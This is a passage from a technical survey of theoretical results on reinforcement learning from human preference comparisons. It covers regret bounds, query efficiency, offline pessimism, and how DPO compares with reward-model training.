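but differ by at least α on x. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every item is independent of the ones before it, for a common threshold of α or more. For linear functions of d features it is about d, up to a logarithm. At the other extreme, take a million items and functions that are either zero everywhere or one on a single item and zero elsewhere. However many items a learner has tested, the next one can still surprise it, so the eluder dimension is a million.

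PbOP, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, follows the same plan as that of Pacchiano and colleagues but doesn't need a reward. The learner uses least squares to fit a function that gives the probability that the judge prefers the first of two trajectories. It keeps every function that is close to the fit on past pairs, and measures its uncertainty about a new pair by the largest disagreement between any two of these functions. It also keeps the policies that could still win at least half the time against every rival, and runs the two of these policies whose comparison is most uncertain. The analysis assumes that some policy wins at least half the time against every other.

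The eluder dimension D limits how often large disagreements can occur. The functions that remain differ on past pairs by a total squared amount of about log N, where N is the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class closely. A disagreement larger than ε can therefore occur at most about D log N/ε² times. The k-th largest disagreement is then at most about √(D log N/k), and summing this bound from k = 1 to T gives about 2√(DT log N).

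With D₁ and N₁ for the preference functions and D₂ and N₂ for the dynamics, the bound of Chen and colleagues is

regret ≤ Õ( √(D₁T log N₁) + √(D₂HT log N₂) ).

Regret here is measured in win probability, so it does not depend directly on the size of the returns, but the slope of the link still matters. For a link applied to d features, the bound on the eluder dimension grows with the square of the ratio between the link's largest and smallest slopes. For the logistic curve, that ratio is κ/4. Since log N₁ is about d, the first term is of order κd√T, the same as in the linear analysis.

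If the win probability and the dynamics are linear, with d₁ and d₂ features, the bound becomes d₁√T + d₂√(HT). Chen and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order (d₁ + d₂)√T on some problem. They start from a task in which each trajectory gets a grade of 0 or 1. A learner can turn two grades into a comparison by preferring the trajectory with the higher grade and tossing a coin for ties. An algorithm that learns well from comparisons would therefore also learn well from grades, so a lower bound for grades applies to comparisons too. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √H in the dynamics term, which is 10 for an episode of 100 steps. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the upper bound is the loose one.

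### Exploration that a computer can carry out

Nobody knows how to carry out the policy search in these algorithms efficiently. Even with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, deterministic policies that depend only on the current state and step. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses dynamic programming to avoid listing them. It works backwards from the last step and finds the best action in each state. This requires the score to be a sum over steps, but the uncertainty u(π, π′) is not.

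Yichong Xu and colleagues had already given an efficient algorithm in 2020, in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*. The algorithm explores the environment without a reward and uses an existing dueling bandit algorithm to handle the comparisons. It finds a policy within ε of the best after a finite number of episodes, but it has no regret bound and works only for small numbers of states and actions.

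It also relies on the bandit algorithm's assumptions about preferences, as Pacchiano and colleagues point out. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The stochastic triangle inequality requires that A's margin over C, meaning its probability of winning minus one half, is no larger than A's margin over B plus B's margin over C. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both. In the example with rewards 2, 1 and 0, A's margin over C is 0.38, which is more than each of the other two margins (0.23) and less than their sum (0.46).

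Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, combined a regret bound with polynomial running time by replacing the bonus with random noise. They assume that the return is a sum of per-step rewards and that both rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. In each episode, the learner fits the reward weights to past comparisons and adds Gaussian noise to them, with more noise in directions where past trajectory differences contain little information. The noise therefore reflects uncertainty about whole trajectories, but the noisy weights still define a reward for each step, so dynamic programming can find the best policy for them. The learner also adds noise to its value estimates because it has to learn the dynamics too.

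The second policy is the one from the previous episode, because running the same nearly deterministic policy twice would produce two similar trajectories and an uninformative comparison. The proof also relies on the older policy being independent of the new noise. Over the whole run, the older policies incur about as much regret as the new ones, so the total is about twice the regret of the new policies alone.

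### Deciding when to ask

The algorithm of Wu and Sun also decides whether a comparison is worth a human's time. It draws two sets of noisy weights, computes the reward gap between the two trajectories under each, and asks the judge only if the gaps differ on average by more than a threshold. If the threshold is T^(−b), with b between 0 and 1/2, then up to other factors

regret ≤ Õ(T^(1−b)) and queries ≤ Õ(T^(2b)).

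Over a million episodes, ignoring those factors, b = 1/2 gives a regret of 1,000 with a query in every episode, while b = 1/4 gives a regret of about 32,000 with only 1,000 queries. No algorithm can improve how this trade-off scales with T. Ayush Sekhari and colleagues proved in 2023, for a simpler bandit problem that is a special case of this setting, that any algorithm with regret T^(1−b) must make on the order of T^(2b) queries on some instance of the problem.

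The other factors are much less favourable. The regret bound contains a term of order d^(17/2) H^(11/2) multiplied by a power of κ. With 10 features and 10 steps, d^(17/2) H^(11/2) is 10¹⁴. Under the Bradley-Terry model, κ is about 22,000 if each step can earn a reward of up to 1. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on d and H may be loose. The theorem shows that efficient exploration is possible in principle, but its constants are far too large for the bound to guide a real system.

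### Thompson sampling for richer models

For nonlinear models, Wu and Sun use Thompson sampling: they draw one reward function and one model of the dynamics from the distribution given the data, and compute the best policy for that pair. The regret, averaged over the prior, is again of order √T, with eluder dimensions in place of d. The hard part is now computing the distribution. For neural networks, researchers approximate it by training several networks on resampled data, which the proof doesn't cover. The theorem also holds for a non-Markovian return, but no efficient method is known for finding the best policy for a drawn model in that case.

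Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, directly sample value functions, which give the expected future return of each action in each state. They measure complexity by the Bellman eluder dimension, which applies the eluder idea to the differences between a candidate function's values and the reward plus its value one step later. Their regret bound is of order κH√(DT log N), where D is this dimension and N measures the size of the class of candidate functions. They assume that the class contains the true value function and that computing values one step back from any function in the class gives another function in the class.

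The proof does not guarantee the √T rate, because it enlarges the class to include every distribution that the data could produce. The judge's answers over T episodes can form 2^T different sequences, so even a finite class can grow until log N is proportional to T. The bound is then linear in T. Feng and Fu concede this and suggest rounding the functions to a fixed precision.

More seriously, the proof applies a bound on the reward gap between whole trajectories to values at single steps, which comparisons don't determine. Adding 0.1 to every reward at step 1 and subtracting 0.1 from every reward at step 2 lowers every value at step 2 without changing any comparison. Wu and Sun avoid this problem by working with differences between trajectories throughout. Feng and Fu also give κ = 2 for the Bradley-Terry model, which can't be right, because one over the slope of the logistic curve is at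 least 4.

### Smooth rewards and dynamics

Kernel methods replace a fixed list of features with an assumption of smoothness. A kernel measures how similar two state-action pairs are, and the choice of kernel determines how smooth the unknown functions must be. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) assumes that both rewards and dynamics are smooth in this sense. Its algorithm, PROSTO, extends the approach of Wu and Sun by adding a random smooth function to the estimated reward instead of random weights. PROSTO runs in time polynomial in the number of episodes.

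Its regret grows more slowly than T but faster than √T. For the widely used Matérn kernels, let c = 1 + 2ν/m, where ν is the smoothness and m the number of dimensions of a state-action pair. Then, for large T,

regret ≤ Õ( κH^(5/2) T^(1 − (c−1)²/(2c(c+1))) ).

The exponent approaches 1/2 only for extremely smooth functions. It is 0.73 for c = 5 and 0.92 for c = 2. With 10 dimensions and a smoothness of 5/2, c is 1.5 and the exponent is 0.97. Halving the bound on average regret then takes about a billion times as many episodes, compared with four times as many at the √T rate.

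Kernels cause part of the difficulty, even with numerical rewards. In that setting, the first algorithm with sublinear regret for all Matérn kernels appeared in 2024, and nobody knows whether it can run in polynomial time. That algorithm divides the space into small regions and treats each separately. This fails with comparisons of whole trajectories, because the learner can't tell in advance which regions a trajectory will visit. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether their rate is the best possible. *UBP2* (2026), which plans with Gaussian processes, also has sublinear regret for linear kernels and for the very smooth RBF kernel when the number of dimensions is fixed.

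None of these results gives √T regret in polynomial time for a non-Markovian return. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, except in the first row.

| Work | Setting and main assumptions | Guarantee | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novoseller and colleagues | Few states; per-step rewards; linear link | S√(2AT log A), in the limit, averaged over a prior; T counts steps | Efficient |
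| Xu and colleagues | Few states; transitivity and triangle inequality | Policy within ε of the best; no regret bound | Efficient |
| Pacchiano and colleagues, known dynamics | Return linear in trajectory features; logistic link | (κ + BW)d√T + W√(κBdT) | No efficient method known |
| Pacchiano and colleagues, unknown dynamics | The same, with few states | κd√T + H²√(SAdT) + H^(3/2) S√(AdT) | No efficient method known |
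| Chen and colleagues | Small eluder dimensions; one policy beats or ties all others | √(D₁T log N₁) + √(D₂HT log N₂), in win probability | No efficient method known |
| Wu and Sun, linear | Per-step rewards and dynamics linear in known features | T^(1−b) regret with T^(2b) queries | Polynomial for the logistic link |
| Wu and Sun, nonlinear | Small eluder dimensions; known prior | Order √T, averaged over the prior | Needs sampling from the distribution given the data |
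| Feng and Fu | Small Bellman eluder dimension; class closed under one-step lookahead | κH√(DT log N), with a doubtful step in the proof | Needs sampling from the distribution given the data |
| Pavlovic and colleagues | Smooth per-step rewards and dynamics; logistic link | Between √T and T, depending on smoothness | Polynomial |

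## Is a comparison worth less than a numerical reward?

The returns of two trajectories determine which is better, but a comparison isn't enough to recover the returns. A comparison therefore can't contain more information than the two numbers. Yet regret bounds for comparisons can grow like √T, as they do for numerical rewards, so in those settings any increase in the bound from using comparisons must be in the constants multiplying √T.

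Under the Bradley-Terry model, one comparison of two replies is as informative about the gap between their rewards as a direct measurement of that gap with variance equal to one over the slope of the link function. That variance is 4 for a tie, 150 at a gap of 5 and 22,000 at a gap of 10. If a grader instead scores each reply with an independent random error of standard deviation s, the difference between the two scores has variance 2s². One comparison is as informative as two scores with s = 1.4 for a tie, 8.7 at a gap of 5 and 105 at a gap of 10. So a comparison can replace two rough scores when the replies are close in quality, but only two very noisy scores when its outcome is nearly certain.

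### Turning comparisons into rewards

Wang and colleagues argue that preferences cost little extra, because a learner can convert them into rewards and then run an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. Their Preference-to-Reward interface (P2R) sits between the algorithm and the human judges. It keeps a set of candidate rewards that are still plausible, and works as follows:

1. Run a random policy once and store the resulting trajectory, τ₀.
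2. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a trajectory τ, check how far the candidates disagree about τ's lead over τ₀. If they agree to within a tolerance of 2ε₀, return any candidate's value without asking anyone.
3. Otherwise, have people compare τ with τ₀ m times, and use the link function to turn the share of wins into a gap. Return that gap as the reward.
4. Discard every candidate that fits the gaps collected so far too poorly.

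Suppose the tolerance is 0.2. If the candidates' estimates of τ's lead lie between 0.8 and 0.9, P2R returns a value in that range. If they lie between 0.1 and 0.9, P2R collects, say, 100 comparisons. If τ wins 65 of them, the reward is log(65/35) = 0.62, and P2R discards candidates far from this value. Measuring all rewards relative to τ₀ does not affect the choice of policy.

P2R queries only trajectories whose rewards are still uncertain, so it queries at most about d of them, where d is the eluder dimension of the reward class. It makes m comparisons for each one, and these must estimate the reward gap accurately enough to keep the true reward among the candidates. The squared errors of up to d gaps must sum to less than ε₀²/4, so each gap can be off by only about ε₀/√d, which takes m of order dκ²/ε₀². The total is therefore of order d²κ²/ε₀² comparisons.

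The theorem needs an algorithm that tolerates slightly wrong rewards. If the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best in C episodes, even when every reward is off by up to g, then with P2R it still needs only C episodes, plus

Õ(d²κ²/g²) comparisons.

Wang and colleagues compare this with two simpler plans. Asking people about every trajectory would make the human workload grow with the number of episodes. Learning the whole reward function before training, without a good existing dataset, would require an exploration phase at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself.

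### Episodes and human judgments

For an environment with S states and A actions, Wang and colleagues combine P2R with a standard algorithm that tolerates errors of order ε/H. Here people compare single steps, meaning one action in one state with another, and d is about SA. The result is

Õ(H³SA/ε²) episodes and Õ(κ²H²S²A²/ε²) comparisons.

Learning from preferences takes the same number of episodes as learning from numerical rewards. The table gives the values of both formulas for ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms. It assumes that the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so κ is 5.1 under the Bradley-Terry model.

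| State-action pairs (SA) | Steps (H) | Episodes | Comparisons | Comparisons per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 250,000 | 26 million | 100 |
| 20 | 100 | 2 billion | 10 billion | 5 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 2 trillion | 1 trillion | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 trillion | 2,600 trillion | 2,600 |

Comparisons dominate unless H exceeds κ²SA, which is about 520 steps for 20 state-action pairs. In the first row, people would have to compare each state-action pair with the same fixed pair about 1.3 million times. The proof also treats those answers as independent, which is hard to arrange because someone who sees the same two items again will probably repeat their first answer.

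Part of this comparison count comes from the proof. With only 20 separate pairs, measuring each gap to within ε/H would be enough, which removes one factor of SA and leaves 1.3 million comparisons in total. Replacing the worst-case error with the standard error removes one factor of κ and leaves roughly 250,000, the same as the number of episodes. For small problems, the claim that learning from preferences needs little extra data is therefore more plausible than the theorem suggests.

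It is less plausible when people judge whole trajectories. With five steps, returns can differ by 5, so κ rises from 5.1 to 150 and κ² grows about 870-fold. The fixed trajectory τ₀ makes this worse because it comes from a random policy. As the learner improves, its trajectories beat τ₀ almost every time, so the answers provide less and less information about how good those trajectories are.

The number of comparisons also depends on the tolerance g. Wang and colleagues show that any reinforcement learning algorithm can be made to tolerate errors of order 1/C, where C is the number of episodes. An algorithm that tolerates only errors this small needs on the order of d²κ²C² comparisons, which grows with the square of the number of episodes. The number of comparisons is independent of the number of episodes only for algorithms that are already robust.

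### A general bound from 2026

P2R finds a good policy but has no regret bound. In *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL* (2026), Mao, Fan and colleagues proved a √T regret bound for preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) with general function approximation, where the learner can use a broad class of candidate functions instead of a table or a fixed list of features. Their algorithm, Recursive Trajectory-based Preference Q-Learning (RTPQ), estimates value functions. PbOP, an earlier algorithm by Chen and colleagues, also has a √T bound for broad function classes, but it learns a model of the dynamics.

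The bound depends on a new complexity measure, the Dual Episodic Eluder Dimension (DEED). It adapts the eluder dimension to two difficulties at once: the judge sees only whole trajectories, and the answer concerns only the difference between them. In linear decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features, DEED is of order dH, and the bound is

regret ≤ Õ( dH√T · max(H^(3/2), κ) ).

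Mao and colleagues say that the framework recovers the best known bounds for two special cases, dueling bandits and learning from one numerical score per trajectory. They conclude that learning from preferences is not fundamentally less efficient than learning from numerical rewards.

Other work supports the same conclusion for sample complexity. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that receives a single number at the end of each trajectory. The paper measures difficulty by coverability, C_cov, which is small if one fixed distribution over states and actions gives reasonable weight to everything that any candidate policy does. If d measures the size of the function classes, on the order of C_cov·dH³/ε² episodes are enough to find a policy within ε of the best. The bound keeps the same form when the learner instead receives a comparison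 between its trajectory and one from a fixed reference policy.

Their algorithm chooses the reward and the value function together, so that the pair gives a high estimated return and still fits the data. Since comparisons determine only differences in return, the version for preferences maximises the estimated advantage over the reference policy. Chen, Jia and colleagues also show that fitting the reward first and exploring afterwards can fail completely, because a wrong reward can keep the learner in a region where it never gathers the data needed to correct that reward.

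The comparison between preferences and numerical rewards looks similar for fixed datasets. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the proof for preferences follows the one for numerical returns, except that the term for errors in the reward depends on the curvature of the preference loss.

### What the equivalence leaves out

All these results compare how fast the bounds change with T or ε for a fixed judge, which κ describes. In Mao and colleagues' bound, if an episode has ten steps that can each earn up to 1, H^(3/2) is 32 but κ is 22,000. κ therefore determines the bound, making it about 700 times larger than the horizon alone would. Since average regret falls like 1/√T, reaching the same guarantee takes nearly 500,000 times as many episodes.

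If the whole return lies between 0 and 1, κ is only 5.1, and the horizon term is the larger one from three steps onwards. The bound then includes no penalty for near-certain comparisons, but the judge prefers the worst possible trajectory to the best one 27% of the time. If the judge were more reliable, rescaling the rewards to this range wouldn't help, because the link function would become steeper by the same factor. Chen, Jia and colleagues normalise returns to this range and multiply the gap between them by a parameter β inside the logistic curve. Their bound has a hidden constant that depends on β, and at β = 10 the curve is as flat at its ends as in the ten-step example.

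It is unclear how much of this penalty is unavoidable. A learner that compares its two best candidates mostly makes close comparisons, where the logistic curve is steepest, so near-certain comparisons should matter mainly at the beginning. For this reason, the leading terms of Zhang and Ying's bound depend only on the slope at zero. This reasoning does not apply to an algorithm that always compares against a fixed reference policy.

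The equivalence also depends on the function class. Chen, Jia and colleagues assume realizability and completeness, much as Feng and Fu do. Realizability means that the function classes contain the true functions, and completeness means that a second class contains every one-step lookahead. Enlarging the function class makes realizability easier to satisfy but can make completeness harder, because every added function creates new one-step lookaheads that the second class must contain.

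For P2R, the class has to include every candidate reward shifted by an unknown constant, because comparisons only give information about differences in reward. This hardly changes the eluder dimension of linear rewards. For a general class of dimension d, Wang and colleagues can only bound the dimension of the enlarged class by order Hd^(3/2)/ε. The number of comparisons could then grow like 1/ε⁴ or faster instead of 1/ε².

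Few of these algorithms can run on large problems. P2R is efficient on small tabular problems. For richer classes, step 2 requires a search for the two plausible rewards that disagree most, and the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm may also be intractable. The method of Chen, Jia and colleagues requires solving a minimisation inside a maximisation, which they acknowledge is computationally inefficient. If the dynamics are deterministic, as in text generation, they can drop the inner minimisation and the completeness assumption, but they prove this only for numerical scores. Kaufmann and colleagues list it as an open question whether an algorithm can work without tracking every policy that may still be best and without relying on an optimisation step that nobody knows how to carry out.

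### When ratings do worse

So far the numerical rewards have been correct on average, but people's ratings may not be. Kaufmann and colleagues report a result that favours comparisons from *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The learner has a fixed dataset of ratings, and each episode has one step. On average, the ratings keep the order of the true rewards but distort the distances between them. In the main example, true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the average rating is the square of the true reward, so rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04.

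Squaring the rewards makes poor options hard to tell apart. The average of n ratings has an error of order 1/√n. An option with reward x has an average rating of x², so the learner can distinguish it from an option with reward 0 only if x² is larger than about 1/√n, or x is larger than about n^(−1/4). Ji and colleagues prove that the loss can be of this order even if the data cover every option equally. If comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards, the loss falls like n^(−1/2). Halving the loss therefore takes four times as many comparisons, but sixteen times as many ratings.

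They also construct problems in which the loss from ratings does not shrink as the dataset grows. The learner subtracts a penalty from options with few ratings and bases the penalty on the variance of the noise. But the noise produces extreme values more often than the penalty allows for, so a bad option with only a few ratings can rank first. The failure is due more to this algorithm than to ratings themselves, because a learner that knows the distribution of the noise can set a larger penalty. The loss then shrinks with more data, though the distortion still slows it down.

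The comparison of rates is also uneven because it assumes distorted ratings but undistorted preferences. When Ji and colleagues apply the same distortion to both, the advantage of preferences disappears. For two options whose average ratings lie between 0 and 1, they state that the number of ratings needed is less than σ²/4 times the number of comparisons, where σ² here is the variance of the rating noise. Learning from ratings would then take fewer samples whenever σ² is at most 4.

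That constant seems to favor ratings too much. Suppose the average ratings are 0.4 and 0.6 and the noise is Gaussian. Picking the better option with 95% confidence takes about 270 comparisons. It takes about the same number of ratings if σ² is 1, and about 1,080 if σ² is 4. But even when σ² is 1, a rating is very poor because its standard error is as large as the whole scale. More careful ratings would need fewer samples than comparisons here.

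Ji and colleagues infer from the practical success of preference-based methods that people's comparisons probably contain less bias and noise than their ratings. This is plausible, and they cite experiments in which people choose accurately among a few options. But the success of a training method is indirect evidence about its annotators, and the theorems assume the difference in bias that would explain that success. Whether a comparison is worth more than a rating therefore depends mainly on how people judge, which has to be tested in experiments with annotators.

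### Choosing what to ask

An engineer can also make each comparison more informative by choosing which pair to compare. Liu and colleagues treat this as an experimental design problem, in which each query should add as much as possible to the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine unknown parameters. With linear rewards, comparing two replies whose features differ by x adds σ′(g)xxᵀ, where g is the reward gap. A useful pair therefore has similar rewards but differs in a direction the learner knows little about. In practice g is an estimate, so an early mistake in the reward model can lead to poor queries.

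The information in a comparison also depends on the annotator. Suppose annotator j prefers the better reply with probability σ(βⱼg), where a larger βⱼ means fewer mistakes. The information is then βⱼ²σ′(βⱼg)xxᵀ. Near a tie, an annotator with β = 2 provides four times as much information as one with β = 1. At a gap of g = 5, the more careful annotator provides only about 1/37 as much, because they almost never choose the worse reply.

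Theorists have begun to bound the savings. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) presents a method that selects pairs adaptively, with a bound on the number of labels that depends on the difficulty of the particular problem instead of the worst case. Kaufmann and colleagues describe another method, REGIME, which collects trajectories that should be informative about the reward before asking for any labels, so people do not have to wait while the system trains. For linear rewards, REGIME provably needs fewer comparisons than the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues.

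One experiment suggests that the savings can be substantial. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter language model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. The baseline collected all its comparisons on replies from the initial model, then fitted a reward model and trained the language model on it. The new method updated both models after every 64 comparisons. It also attached several small networks to the reward model, each with its own estimate of the reward, and used the differences between their estimates as a measure of uncertainty when choosing which replies to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the baseline's result with 200,000.

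Better queries explain only part of this tenfold saving. The new method also collected comparisons on its own latest replies and added a small positive constant to the training signal, which kept performance from collapsing. A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, chose between replies according to the Bradley-Terry formula and also did the final evaluation. The choices therefore satisfied the Bradley-Terry assumption, which real annotators may violate. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that the saving would reach a thousandfold at a million comparisons.

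Smaller studies give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on 1,400 comparisons from a simulated annotator. Its accuracy averaged 59.7% over three runs with the best of five query settings and 56.1% with random pairs. With 3,500 comparisons, accuracy was 63.5% and 54.9%, but each figure came from a single run. They also note that an early form of active querying in RLHF, which picked the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most, made results worse on some tasks.

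The best pairs for estimating a reward may not be the best ones for training a policy. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) matched or exceeded the results of standard datasets with as little as a sixth of the annotations. Their two new selection methods favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, which give fine-tuning a clear example of what to prefer. Selection by Fisher information instead favours pairs with similar predicted quality.

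## What can be learned from a fixed set of comparisons?

Engineers often can't choose their comparisons. They may be working from a public dataset, or their contract with the annotators may have ended. Theorists call this the offline problem. The learner must return a policy using only a fixed set of n comparisons. It can't correct a wrong estimate by getting new comparisons, so its success depends on which replies the judge saw.

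### One lucky win

Take again the replies A, B and C with rewards 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of A with B, of which A won 731, and a single comparison of B with C, which C won. C beats B with probability 0.27, so this result isn't rare.

The maximum likelihood estimate of A's lead over B is 1.0, with a standard error of 0.07. C has won its only comparison, so its estimated lead over B is as large as the learner allows. A learner that picks the reply with the highest estimate chooses C, the worst reply, and loses 2. Even after a million comparisons of A with B, C would still win its only comparison 27% of the time, so the expected loss would stay at 0.54.

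A pessimistic learner ranks each reply by the lowest value still consistent with the data. For A, that value is about two standard errors below the estimate. For C, it is a lead of −2.9 over B, because at the 5% level a single win excludes only leads under which C would beat B less than one time in twenty.

| Reply | Estimated lead over B | Lowest plausible lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.86 |
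| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | No upper limit | −2.9 |

The pessimistic learner therefore picks A, but only because the table measures leads over B. If the learner measured leads over C instead, C's lead over itself would certainly be zero, while A's lead over C could be very negative, so the learner would pick C. Zhu and colleagues include such a reference point in their algorithm and suggest using the features most common in the data.

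### Coverage

Pessimism succeeds here because the data contain plenty of evidence about the best reply. Coverage is the degree to which the data contain the behaviour of the policy one wants to learn. For linear rewards it has an exact definition. As before, let xᵢ be the difference in features between the two replies in comparison i, and let Σ be the average of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ. Write φ(π) for the average features of the replies that policy π produces and v for the features of the reference point. The coverage coefficient of π is

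c(π) = √( (φ(π) − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(π) − v) ).

A small coefficient means good coverage. In the example, if A and C have one feature each and B is the reference, the coefficient is 1.0 for "always A" and 31.6 (the square root of 1,001) for "always C".

Pessimistic maximum likelihood builds on the earlier error bound for the estimated weights ŵ. Let b be the right side of that bound. With high probability, the true weights w* lie in a confidence set around ŵ, which contains every w whose root-mean-square disagreement with ŵ over the compared pairs is at most b. The lowest value of a policy over this set, relative to the reference, is

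⟨ŵ, φ(π) − v⟩ − b·c(π).

So the learner takes the estimated value, subtracts a penalty proportional to the coverage coefficient, and picks the policy with the highest result.

The guarantee follows in three steps. The chosen policy's true value is at least its pessimistic value, because w* is in the set. Its pessimistic value is at least that of the best policy π*, because the learner picked the highest. And the pessimistic value of π* is at most 2b·c(π*) below its true value, with one b·c(π*) for the error in the estimate and another for the penalty. Therefore

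loss ≤ 2b·c(π*), which is of order κ·c(π*)·√((d + log(1/δ))/n).

Only the coverage of the best policy matters, so the dataset needs few or no comparisons of bad replies. If the data cover the best policy poorly, the same argument applies to any other policy, so the learner does nearly as well as the best policy that the data do cover. But if C were the best reply in the example, its coefficient would grow like √n as comparisons of A with B accumulated. This would cancel the 1/√n in b, so the bound would never shrink.

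Zhu and colleagues also show that no method can do better than order Λ√(d/n) on every problem whose coverage coefficient is at most Λ. Pessimism therefore has the best possible dependence on n, d and coverage, though not necessarily on κ.

### Where the plain estimate fails

The other half of their result is a problem on which the plain estimate has an average loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the dataset contains, while the pessimistic policy's loss falls like 1/√n. There are four replies, with rewards −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. The judge compares the first with the second n − 1 times and the second with the third once. If the second wins that one comparison, which happens with probability 0.27, the estimate ranks the first two replies above the other two, and the learner loses about 1. For large n, its average loss is therefore at least about 0.27, which is above the stated 0.1.

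The fourth reply is the best in this problem, but it appears in no comparison. The data still cover it because its only feature is the one in which the first and second replies differ, and the judge compared those two n − 1 times. Its coverage coefficient is about 1. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the estimated gaps on the compared pairs became steadily more accurate. The plain policy did not improve, while the pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero.

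Pessimism also fails when the best reply shares no feature with anything in the data. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the best reply has a reward of 1 and the others have at most 0, yet a pessimistic learner never picks the best one, even with unlimited data. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the coverage coefficient is infinite. No other method could reliably find that reply from those comparisons either.

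For nonlinear reward models, the error bound of Zhu and colleagues contains a term that does not shrink as n grows. The main result of Chen, Chen and colleagues removes this term and gives an error of order 1/√n without pessimism. It assumes that the reward changes smoothly with its parameters, that the parameters lie in a bounded region, and that the comparisons give information about every direction in parameter space.

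The last condition is much stronger than coverage of one good policy. A dataset of n comparisons can cover at most n directions, so a network with more parameters than comparisons always violates this condition, and the bound is then uninformative. The theorem is more useful for small models. In a test on the simulated robot HalfCheetah, a reward model with 84 parameters reached 73% accuracy from 100 comparisons. Adding 50 samples chosen to improve the worst-covered direction raised accuracy to 96%, while adding 50 random samples raised it to 77%.

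There is also no known way to compute a confidence set for a large network, so engineers have to approximate pessimism. Zhu and colleagues argue that the usual penalty for moving away from the base model does this by keeping the policy near replies that the data cover.

### Skipping the reward model

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. It fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method relies on a formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which is 1/η times the policy's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the base model π₀. For a reward r, the best policy gives each reply y a probability proportional to π₀(y)·exp(η·r(y)).

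If the base model gives A, B and C equal probability and η is 1, the best policy gives them 67%, 24% and 9%. The formula also works in reverse. For any policy π, the reward for which it is optimal is

r(y) = (1/η) log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant for each prompt.

The constant cancels when the judge compares two replies to the same prompt. Substituting this reward into the Bradley-Terry likelihood gives DPO's loss. If y⁺ is the preferred reply in a comparison and y⁻ the other one, the loss is the sum over all comparisons of

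−log σ( (1/η) [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] ).

Minimising it is ordinary supervised training. It raises the probability of preferred replies relative to the base model and lowers that of rejected ones.

DPO has the same weakness because it is still maximum likelihood, with the policy's probabilities in place of the reward's parameters. In the dataset with one lucky win, its loss keeps falling as C becomes more probable relative to B. With an equal-probability base model and η = 1, the fitted policy gives C a probability of 98% even if the learner caps C's lead over B at 5. Fitting a reward model under the same cap and then applying the penalty gives the same policy.

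### When the two methods differ

This equality holds whenever every reward in the reward class corresponds to a policy in the policy class, and vice versa. The two methods then maximise the same likelihood and return the same policy. They differ only when one class is simpler or more accurate than the other.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the methods for linear rewards with d_R features and policies with d_P features, where the log-probabilities are linear up to normalisation. They measure the loss in true reward, without the penalty. Both methods lose something because the penalty keeps them near the base model, and this part is of order 1/η. The remaining loss is of order

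√(d_R/n) for reward modelling and η·d_P/n for DPO.

Both expressions also contain a factor for the worst-covered direction in feature space, since neither method is pessimistic. With reward modelling, the learner can remove the effect of the penalty by making η arbitrarily large. With DPO, a larger η also increases the statistical error, so the best choice is η of order √(n/d_P), which gives a loss of order √(d_P/n). The comparison then depends on whether the reward class or the policy class has fewer dimensions, and reward modelling has the advantage when rewards are simpler than policies. Nika and colleagues expect this in tasks with many steps, where even a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

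They also conclude that for a fixed penalty and equal dimensions, DPO is better once n is much larger than d, because 1/n falls faster than 1/√n. This is doubtful, because if the two methods use the same features, they return the same policy, and any difference between their rates can only come from how the bounds were proved.

A similar caution applies to their result for nonlinear rewards. If the best linear fit is off by up to ε, the bound for reward modelling gains a term of 2ε that more data can't remove. For DPO, the extra term is at most of order 1/η times the divergence between the best policy in the class and the ideal one. They propose to shrink this term by letting η grow like √n. But as η grows, the ideal policy concentrates on the best reply, and the divergence can grow in proportion to η. The term then stays constant, unless the best policy in the class also concentrates on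 that reply.

### The effect of a wrong class

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) eliminate statistical error by assuming unlimited comparisons of replies from the base model. They measure performance as the true reward minus the KL penalty. The result depends on whether the reward class contains the true reward and whether the policy class contains the ideal policy.

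| True reward in its class | Ideal policy in its class | Outcome with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
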